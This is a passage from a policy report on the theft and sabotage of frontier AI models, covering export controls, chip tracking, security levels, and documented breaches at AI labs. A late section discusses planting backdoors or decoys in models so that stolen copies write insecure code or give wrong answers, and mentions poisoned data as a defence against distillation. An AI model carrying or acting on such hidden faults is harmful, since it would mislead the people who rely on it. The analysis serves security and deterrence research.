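| TSMC's process for its most advanced chips | 2023–2025 | 2025 | Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker |

Many more cases became known after 2022 than before, but a count of prosecutions is a misleading guide to whether the controls increased theft. Both Samsung cases concern events before the controls. In the Google case, a jury convicted the former engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for uploading more than a thousand confidential documents to a personal account, as The Cipher Brief recounts. Prosecutors dated the first uploads to May 2022, five months before the controls. In the TSMC case, the alleged beneficiary was a Japanese company that could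 buy any chips it wanted. The six well-known cases are also too few to measure how often theft happens.

American intelligence assessments also suggest that theft was common before the controls began in 2022. The 2025 Annual Threat Assessment stated that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies in Asia, Europe and North America, and that Chinese entities were involved in up to 80 per cent of American economic espionage cases as of 2021.

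Spies appear to have become more interested in chips. In July 2025 the American security firm Proofpoint reported that three hacking groups it linked to China had targeted Taiwan's chip industry between March and June. It thought the campaigns probably reflected China's wish to make its own chips, particularly in light of American and Taiwanese export controls. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in May 2025 that Chinese spying on the Netherlands was intensifying and that the chip industry was a focus. The country is home to ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Neither account proves that the controls caused the spying, but both are consistent with that explanation.

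Other factors could also explain any rise in theft. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, and AI models and chips became far more valuable. China had already made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015. Companies and prosecutors also began to look harder for theft, so they would have found more of it even if the amount of theft had not changed. A good test would use the dates of the thefts to compare restricted technologies with others that China wanted just as much but could buy freely. If theft of the restricted technologies rose faster, the controls would be a likely cause.

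On the public evidence, export controls have probably increased China's interest in stealing chipmaking knowledge, and they have pushed its companies towards smuggling chips, renting computing power and distilling models. CNAS presents industrial espionage as one of China's responses to the shortage. This evidence does not show whether attempts to steal model weights have increased.

Front companies can also obtain restricted chips directly from the manufacturer. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after investigators found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The November 2026 rule makes such deception harder by requiring a licence when a factory transfers certain advanced chips for a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised.

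### Data centres in third countries

After 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia increasingly rented computing power to Chinese customers. A Chinese developer that trains a model in Malaysia has to put its data and weights on machines that another company operates. It can encrypt the stored files, but the chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. The operator, or a spy who recruited one of its staff, might then be able to copy the weights. The export controls have therefore probably made some Chinese models easier for the United States to steal, although most of this literature considers only Chinese theft of American models.

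American models can be exposed abroad too. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, approved countries and companies could get large numbers of chips and the most advanced American models if they accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule that replaced it in November concentrates on who owns and uses the computing power. A data centre's operator can know all of its customers and still have weak defences against spies or drones.

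The new rule may also push chips into other countries again. Its country licence requirements do not apply to American-owned operations in Malaysia or Singapore that meet the reporting requirements, which gives American companies an advantage there. In the United Arab Emirates, BIS has approved some organisations to receive chips without a licence and presumes it will approve most other applications. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that BIS may add more countries if smugglers move elsewhere. A smuggler driven out of Singapore might choose a country with less experience of inspecting data centres.

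Controls can also change the incentives for sabotage. A state that cannot easily replace its chips loses more when an enemy destroys them, so its data centres become more valuable targets. A state cut off from TSMC's best chips also has less to lose if somebody attacks TSMC. China still depends on the company for many other products, so this effect may be small, but it would grow if the controls covered more kinds of chip.

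### Tracking chips after sale

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and report suspected diversion. One way to check a chip's location is for a trusted server to send it a coded message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, that reply would show that the chip was not in China, roughly 2,000 kilometres to the north. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer without putting the chip's secret key in another device.

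The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing. Foster's account became more credible on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips.

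The version of the bill a House committee passed in March would also allow other methods, such as periodic inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the owner could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also criticises the bill for giving the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. A stolen model would normally lose its lead in less time than that.

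Location tracking can help detect smuggled chips, but it does not show who is using a chip remotely. If a Chinese company rented a chip in Malaysia, the chip would correctly report its location as Malaysia. Tracking would not affect Huawei's chips or Nvidia chips already in China that lack the feature. It may also deter buyers, since China's internet regulator cited such proposals when it questioned Nvidia about the H20.

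### Export controls on models

In June 2026, an order to Anthropic covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 extended export controls to finished models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the models' ability to find serious software flaws prompted the order. The controls were brief, according to the journalists Shepard and Eastland, but they showed how quickly the US government could cut off foreign customers, including those in allied countries.

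An export control on models makes theft more attractive by removing the legal alternative. Unlike a control on chips, it does not limit how many copies a thief can run, and a spy would ignore the licence requirement. The control might still help protect the model, because fewer customers would mean fewer accounts for attackers to misuse and fewer opportunities for distillation.

In January 2025, the United States wrote a general licence requirement for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Officials can still give orders to individual companies, as they did in June, but foreign customers cannot easily predict which models those orders will cover. An ally might respond by building its own models or using open-weight ones, which would be safer than stealing from the United States.

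### The argument over tighter controls

Transformer argues that the United States should tighten the controls because China still depends on American chips and could not replace them for years. It says even a temporary advantage in computing power could become permanent if AI begins to improve itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants strong chip controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in them, but Liang's remarks support the claim of a chip shortage. Liang also had a reason to stress the shortage, because it gave his investors an explanation for DeepSeek's lag.

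Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Without foreign competition, Chinese chipmakers have more customers and more money for research. Nvidia would profit from those sales, but Transformer, which disagrees with Huang about policy, accepts that controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

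Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips. The prototype had not yet made a usable chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. The Dutch government had blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019, so the American controls of 2022 were not the only motive.

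For theft, the length of the shortage matters more than whether China eventually overcomes it. A stolen model keeps its lead for only a few months. If Huawei's shortage lasts at least three years, as Liang expects, it will limit how widely China can use any model it steals now for as long as that model is ahead. Selling China more chips would reduce its reason to steal but let it run more copies of any model it stole. Tighter controls would have the opposite effects, and they would do little to stop a thief who needed only 16 chips.

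Nvidia has recently softened its position. Huang resigned in November after reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, an accusation China calls groundless. The company reinstated him about two weeks later. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia then signalled it was open to government limits on exporting its most advanced chips to American adversaries. The same article describes four bills before Congress. The right-hand column of the table gives the inferred effect of each bill on theft.

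| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on theft |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules | A longer shortage, because a president could not relax the rules as easily |
| Chip Security Act | Require chipmakers to track advanced chips | More reason to steal models, but fewer smuggled chips to run them on |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | More reason to steal chipmaking knowledge |
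| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department authority over rented computing power | More reason to steal models, with little effect on running them |

Supporters hope to attach the bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate's version already includes several measures on China's access to AI chips, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted his estimate on 3 December, the day Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee.

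## How well the targets are protected and what has been taken so far

Covino and Delaney's sixth premise is that theft and sabotage are feasible. That depends on how much effort the attacker puts in and how well the developer has prepared. Most of the public evidence is about theft.

### How RAND matches attackers with defences

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines five security levels to match. A developer at security level 3 (SL3), for example, can probably stop attackers in the third class and below. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes in their 2026 report on algorithmic insights.

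| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | People and time for one operation | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
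| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than a criminal group, but they are in the third class because they already have access. The budgets for states don't include the tools, spies and legal powers they have built up over decades.

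An operation in the fourth class would cost at most about 1 per cent as much as a training run costing nearly $1 billion, and RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year. An operation in the fifth class could cost as much as the training run itself. A state would mount one to gain time or a military advantage, because the operation would save it little money.

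RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights across nine categories that include software flaws, stolen passwords, suppliers, physical entry and recruited staff. The experts thought eight of the 38 were probably feasible only for the two highest classes of attacker. A company that prepared only for criminals could therefore leave those eight open to a state. Spending more on one category doesn't make up for neglecting another, since strong passwords, for example, don't stop an employee who takes a bribe.

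From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends several independent layers of protection: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose that an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each layer. Its chance of getting through all of them is

0.3² = 9 per cent with two layers,

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8 per cent with four, and

0.3⁸ ≈ 0.007 per cent with eight.

Security layers are rarely independent. One administrator may have access to several of them, or several may rely on the same faulty software. An attacker can also try more than once.

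The experts largely agreed on what the two lowest security levels require, but not on the highest. Some believed the measures in SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". It also judged that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Developers cannot simply take their models offline, because they make much of their money by serving them over the internet.

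That judgement dates from 2024, and defences have probably improved since. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still expect some measures at the top two levels to take years, and think developers may need government help with them.

### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

A developer can limit how fast data may leave the servers that hold a model's weights. At 1 megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days, compared with 22 hours over home broadband, and the thief would have to go unnoticed throughout. The same limit would barely slow the theft of a page of pseudocode, which might take up 4 kilobytes and would pass through in about 0.03 seconds. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work even for weights, and whether they would get in the way of legitimate users.

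Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors against insights. Most come from the earlier report on weights, but six are new, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it. A spy might draw it out of a researcher at a conference, learn it from a former employee or read it off a screen. The experts they consulted worried most about such human sources. They also rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, because these depend on the defender's mistakes, such as an exposed password.

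The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up research so that each person learns only the parts they need. To see why it helps, suppose that everyone who knows a secret has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. If *n* people know it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 3 per cent for 30 people and 63 per cent for 1,000. Some of RAND's experts wanted developers to cut the number of people with authorised access to weights to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. For insights, which many engineers need to know, it would be harder still.

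### What developers claim and promise

Developers choose which of RAND's security levels, if any, to aim for. In February 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protection in line with RAND's second, third or fourth level, depending on what a model could do. Anthropic introduced stronger security in May 2025, but its policy at the time did not commit the company to stopping a state that targeted it specifically.

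OpenAI's security has drawn the most detailed criticism. Five people familiar with the company's practices described them in a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone who could read the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff often modified the tools for testing new models, and three of the sources said nobody regularly checked whether the changes were secure.

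OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains no model weights. It also says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of the sources, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint".

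From the second security level upwards, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. This measure is meant to stop a lone professional with $10,000 to spend. If the sources are right, OpenAI once fell short of it. Whether OpenAI still does is harder to judge, because the claims of improvement come mostly from the company.

### What the highest levels would cost

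The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. At the third, developers start to sort documents by sensitivity, watch for unusual behaviour by employees and ban personal devices from AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to be noticeable but compatible with running a normal company.

At the fourth level, researchers would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, submit their publications for review and work remotely only from approved places. At the fifth level, they could not work remotely on protected insights, and the developer might provide living quarters on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, even though AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

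At SL5, the developer would also keep weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in use by customers. It would not let staff connect an outside device to that network, even to fix a critical fault.

These rules would slow research, though nobody knows by how much. If they slowed it by a fifth, a figure made up for illustration, the developer would lose 2.4 months of progress a year, or about a third of a seven-month lead. A company that adopted them alone could also lose staff to competitors with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture partly to attract employees. Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries.

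Both the experts who wanted the strictest measures and those who stressed the expense accepted that these measures would improve security and were expensive. They disagreed over whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the cost.

### Break-ins and insiders

The best-known cases involve many kinds of attackers, but no one has publicly shown that a state stole a frontier model in any of them.

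| Target and date | Who acted | State involvement | What they took or reached | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | An outsider whose name is not public | None shown | Details of GPT-4 | OpenAI confirms access to internal messages |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, an engineer | A jury found that he meant to benefit China | Designs for AI supercomputers | Proved in court |
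| OpenAI, July 2026 | Three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI | None | Employees' accounts and internal code | OpenAI thanked the researchers for their findings |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Allegedly Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer | None established | Allegedly tried to record executives' meetings | Charged; no verdict reported |
| Anthropic, reported October 2026 | The security company Cathedral | None | Business records and staff messages | Anthropic confirms limited access but disputes Cathedral's account |
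| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Criminals in the first breach; unidentified in the second | None shown | Customers' data, reportedly including model weights | Fireworks confirms both breaches |

OpenAI says the 2023 hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. According to The Indian Express, the hacker still took details about GPT-4, then the company's leading model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, had written an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and shared it with some board members after the intrusion. But the press reports that made the break-in public in July 2024 said OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

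Ding's conviction in January 2026 is the strongest legal evidence of theft for China's benefit. Economic espionage under American law requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it, so the verdict does not prove that Beijing directed him. He took plans for the machines that train models, rather than a model that could be used at once. Those plans would help someone build an AI industry.

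The Hacktron break-in shows how cheap an intrusion can be. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), the three researchers started from OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI models. OpenAI paid them a reward of $6,500. The operation's budget puts it in the second of RAND's five classes, although three people carried it out.

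AI may explain part of the attackers' success. In 2024, RAND defined classes of attacker by their people, time and money, and AI agents now let a small team do more with each. OpenAI's shared repository also had some accidental protection because it was so large and complicated that an intruder might once have struggled to find anything valuable in it. AI agents weaken that protection because they can search the repository quickly.

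### The recorder at OpenAI

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, hid an audio recorder in a conference room where OpenAI's executives discussed sensitive research and dealings with government agencies. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that staff found the device behind a television on 30 September 2026, about two days after somebody put it there. Prosecutors say that security staff found a similar device in his bag on 5 October. Federal agents arrested him four days later, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

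A court filing described by The Indian Express alleges that Alfozan searched internal documents for executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company there. These contacts would fit either a private business motive or spying for a state, and neither is proved. The criminal complaint does not establish that the Saudi government took part, and the authorities have not shown that any recording reached a foreign government.

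The charge is also narrower than espionage. In The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), his lawyer points out that prosecutors charged him under a law on secret recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The lawyer also called the allegations completely out of character.

If the allegations are true, the recorder was meant to capture information that people reveal in conversation, and strong protection for model weights would not have stopped it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose banning outside devices from secure research areas, but only at the fourth level and above.

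### Cathedral and Anthropic

Staff at the AI startup Cathedral spent a few days trying to break into Anthropic and failed. They then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software made by other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Cathedral reported the flaws through a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find them.

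Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but says Cathedral did not reach source code or model weights. Anthropic also says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to a minimum.

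Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so a frightening report is good advertising, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and thought Cathedral had found something important.

Anthropic's assurance about its weights also does not rule out that Cathedral saw valuable insights. Cathedral says employees discussed sensitive details of models in the Slack channels it reached. Anthropic has described the exposed data mainly as business contacts and basic account records. Both descriptions could be accurate, but outsiders cannot tell how much a rival developer would have learned.

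The three incidents of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that outsiders can reach the systems around a model, but they hardly test the protection of the model itself. Hacktron and Cathedral have not reported trying to copy the weights, and a recorder in a conference room could not have copied them. Infobae argues that each AI laboratory is really two companies, one that builds models behind strong defences and another that pays salaries and sells licences with ordinary software. Its claim that all three incidents failed against the stronger defences gives those defences too much credit.

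There is better evidence that a state could get through strong defences. RAND points out that hackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Together with the experts' doubts about SL5, these breaches make it likely that a leading state could steal a frontier model if it made the theft a high enough priority and kept trying. No public case has demonstrated this, so the conclusion rests on states' attacks on other targets and on expert judgement.

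### The breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 companies, discovered one breach on 6 October 2026 and suffered another later that month. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators attributed the first to a well-known criminal group that wanted money. The second came through another company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files and that the attackers remain unidentified.

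Fireworks at first found no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that the company later revised this, writing that the first breach had affected "incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. Inc. Russia, citing the company's statement of 9 November, says the data compromised in the second breach included model weights. Greig's account of the same statement mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data", so the claim about weights needs some caution.

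If attackers did take weights, they probably did not get a frontier model. Fireworks mainly gives developers access to open-weight models, so its customers' private models are likely adapted versions of these. An adapted model could be valuable to a competitor, but a state could download the original for free.

The breaches also show how theft can lead to tampering. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks an access key. According to Inc. Russia, an attacker obtained the key, found more login details in the data it exposed, and used them to publish a malicious extension (add-on software). Cursor says it detected and blocked the attacker's last activity on 1 November. A state that did the same could try to reach the code of everyone who installed the extension.

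Security researchers had warned about companies that host other people's models. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how the security firm Wiz broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and a service run by the software company SAP. The researchers got past the barriers separating customers' data and reached confidential models, datasets and code. They reported the flaws, and the companies fixed them. A developer that keeps its weights with an outside host therefore relies on the host's security, and at Fireworks it also relied on the host's supplier.

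Fireworks was one of at least 14 AI platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November, according to a count by Wiz cited in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz did not find a shared flaw or enough evidence to blame a single group. In several cases the attackers wanted keys that would let them use AI models at someone else's expense. They used one stolen key to send about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and another to send about 1.7 million in 13 hours. Together, these requests cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

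This is theft of computing time. The model itself stays with its owner, who can cancel the key.

### What the lack of a confirmed theft proves

The *International AI Safety Report* states that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. However, some weights had leaked after developers shared them with others. RAND cites Meta's LLaMA, which leaked online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. If Inc. Russia's account is accurate, Fireworks has since confirmed a theft of customers' weights, but nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of an unreleased model from a leading laboratory.

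How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let *π* be the probability that a theft has occurred, before taking the silence into account, and let *d* be the probability that the public would have heard about it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a theft has occurred despite the silence is

π(1 − d) ÷ (1 − πd).

Suppose that *π* is 30 per cent. If half of all thefts would have become public, the probability falls to

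0.3 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 18 per cent.

If only a tenth would have become public, it falls to

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 28 per cent,

which is hardly a change at all. The table gives the result for other starting points.

| Probability before considering the silence | If 90% of thefts would become public | If 50% would | If 10% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
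| 30% | 4% | 18% | 28% |
| 60% | 13% | 43% | 57% |

The public usually hears of a theft only if somebody notices it and then reveals it. If a developer had a 40 per cent chance of noticing a theft, and a noticed theft had a 25 per cent chance of becoming public, then *d*, the overall chance of the public hearing of it, would be 10 per cent. A low figure is plausible for thefts by states, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Sophisticated hackers also often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them.

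Developers also have reasons not to disclose a theft. An announcement could frighten customers and investors, and might help the thief learn what the victim knows. An intelligence agency that discovered the theft by spying on the thief would want to protect its source. Uber notified several American states that hackers had taken drivers' personal details in the Fireworks breach, but rules on reporting stolen personal data might not apply to the theft of a developer's own weights, which need not involve such data.

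Other pressures make disclosure more likely. Large AI companies have many employees, and some talk to journalists, as the accounts of OpenAI's security show. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public as planned, American rules will require them to tell investors about cyber incidents that could significantly affect their business. The government can delay an announcement that would endanger national security, which is most likely when a state has stolen a frontier model.

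A theft can also become public only after the stolen model has lost its whole lead, which might take seven to ten months. The public learned about the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI more than a year later, and prosecutors announced Ding's arrest in March 2024, 22 months after his first uploads. The lack of public reports is therefore some evidence against a theft in 2023, but very little against one in the summer of 2026.

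If a Chinese company had built a public product on a stolen frontier model, the product's test scores would probably have jumped above the trend for Chinese models. Kimi K3's score was in line with that trend, which counts against that kind of theft. It does not count against theft by a spy agency that keeps the model to itself. A developer that stole a few useful insights might also progress only slightly faster, which would be hard to tell apart from the results of good research.

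## When theft or sabotage would not pay

Even if all six of Covino and Delaney's premises are true, a state might still decide against theft. The premises cover what a stolen model would be worth and whether a thief could get it, but not what the state could get by safer means or what it would lose if caught.

### The condition for a profitable theft

Theft pays when

p × (V − A) > C + q × R

where V is the value of the stolen model to the state and A is the value of the best lawful or low-risk alternative, such as an open-weight model or a home-grown one improved by distillation. As before, p is the chance of success, C the cost of the operation, q the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and R the cost of the retaliation.

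The table is in millions of dollars. Its figures are invented except for the operation's cost of $10 million, which is RAND's upper limit for an ordinary operation by a leading state agency. The operation has a one-in-20 chance of success. The victim has a one-in-five chance of identifying the thief, and its retaliation would cost the thief $200 million.

| | Good alternatives | Poor alternatives |
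|---|---|---|
| Value of the stolen model | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Value of the best alternative | 1,600 | 600 |
| What theft adds | 400 | 1,400 |
| Expected gain, at a 5 per cent chance of success | 20 | 70 |
| Cost of the operation | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost of retaliation | 40 | 40 |
| Net result | −30 | +20 |

The thief would need a 12.5 per cent chance of success to break even if it had good alternatives, but only about 3.6 per cent if they were poor. Retaliation matters most when the alternatives are good, because without it the theft would make $10 million even then.

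A top-priority operation is harder to justify. If it cost $1 billion, RAND's upper limit, and had a 60 per cent chance of success, the stolen model would have to be worth about $1.7 billion more than the alternative to break even. A government might pay that if it expected a decisive military advantage, but it would not do so for a better coding assistant.

China's alternatives to theft were getting worse at the end of 2026. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but new American chip restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that defences against distillation would hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner, because they affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on rented chips would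 do more damage to the large training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, these alternatives will lose value in two stages.

Many other states rely on the models that Chinese developers publish. If those releases slow down, these states also have more to gain by stealing from an American laboratory, even though the United States aimed its restrictions mainly at China.

Better security can make theft or sabotage less worthwhile, but a partial improvement may not deter an attack. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender that decides how much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses, followed by an attacker that decides whether to attack. Across 25,921 combinations of costs, full deterrence was the defender's best choice only when finding or repairing weaknesses was cheap enough. In one intermediate example, the defender spent extra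 on both, but attacking stayed profitable and the chance of a break-in was one in three. The costs are abstract numbers, so a real laboratory cannot use them to decide how much to spend.

### Sanctions and lost access

In the example with poor alternatives, a one-in-five chance of identification would deter the thief only if retaliation cost more than $300 million. If the chance were one in 20, retaliation would have to cost more than $1.2 billion.

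Past cases suggest that penalties for hacking are often small and slow. Lee describes a Chinese contractor group whose clients included the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. The group operated from May 2018 until June 2026 and broke into American energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two of its tools. Lee also found little alarm in Taiwan, where the government counted 2.63 million attempted intrusions a day in 2025. A spy agency with this experience would expect to keep operating after being caught. But the theft of a frontier model could provoke a much stronger reaction than another break-in at a government office.

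American threats could have been clearer. In July 2026 Bessent warned only that sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert distillation, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese model developer on the list for distillation. Doing so would leave the government with less to threaten, because a company already on the list risks little more by accepting stolen weights.

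Washington also has to consider China's reaction. China has threatened countermeasures, and in October its commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance, but it did not make their list of the ten most cost-effective measures, which also reflected how hard each would be to carry out.

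A state might also hold back because it could lose access to its rival's chips, models and customers. This threat deters it only while it still has that access, so each new export control weakens the deterrent. The November 2026 rule preserves some of it, because the Commerce Department will decide case by case whether existing data centres may keep serving Chinese companies. The department could refuse permission if China stole a model.

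The loss would hurt some companies more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, some of which mix Nvidia and Chinese hardware. The Ministry of State Security would still have its own computers if Moonshot lost access to rented ones. The threat would therefore restrain the ministry only if China's leaders made it consider the companies' losses.

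### Stealing a tampered model

A developer could leave a decoy for thieves to find, or plant a backdoor in a model it expected them to steal. The United States used a similar tactic during the Cold War, according to Gus Weiss, a White House official. He later wrote that it had learned in the early 1980s which technologies the Soviets were trying to acquire, and had arranged for them to get faulty chips, turbines and factory plans.

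Let f be the chance that the stolen copy is a bad one, L the harm it would do to the thief and G the gain from a sound copy. The left side of the condition becomes

p × ((1 − f) × G − f × L).

In the example with poor alternatives, G is $1.4 billion. If one copy in ten were bad, theft would stop paying once the expected harm from a bad copy reached $2.6 billion. If three in ten were bad, theft would not pay even if a bad copy were worthless but harmless.

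A thief could reduce this risk by testing the model against the developer's published results, which would expose a weak decoy. Only a strong model would pass, and few developers would want to give one away as a decoy. The thief could also run the model on an isolated network, where it could not send information to the developer. Isolation would not stop the model from writing insecure code or giving wrong answers on chosen subjects, and a smaller model distilled from it might inherit these faults.

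The risk that a stolen model contains a backdoor matters less in mathematics or AI research, where people can check many of the results, than in military planning. A backdoor in the laboratory's only working copy could also affect its own staff and customers. A separate decoy would avoid this, but it has to look easier to reach than the real model without looking like a trap.

Companies that distil models face a similar danger. Mahmood lists altered answers and deliberately poisoned data among the defences developers could use against them.

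### Whether spies would share a stolen model

A spy agency might not give a stolen model to private companies. The more engineers who used it, the more likely someone would be to reveal the theft, and the rival might then find and cut off the agency's access. The agency would also have to choose which of several competing companies to help. If the agency kept the model to itself, it could use it for hacking and analysis, but China's developers would not get the faster research described in the third premise.

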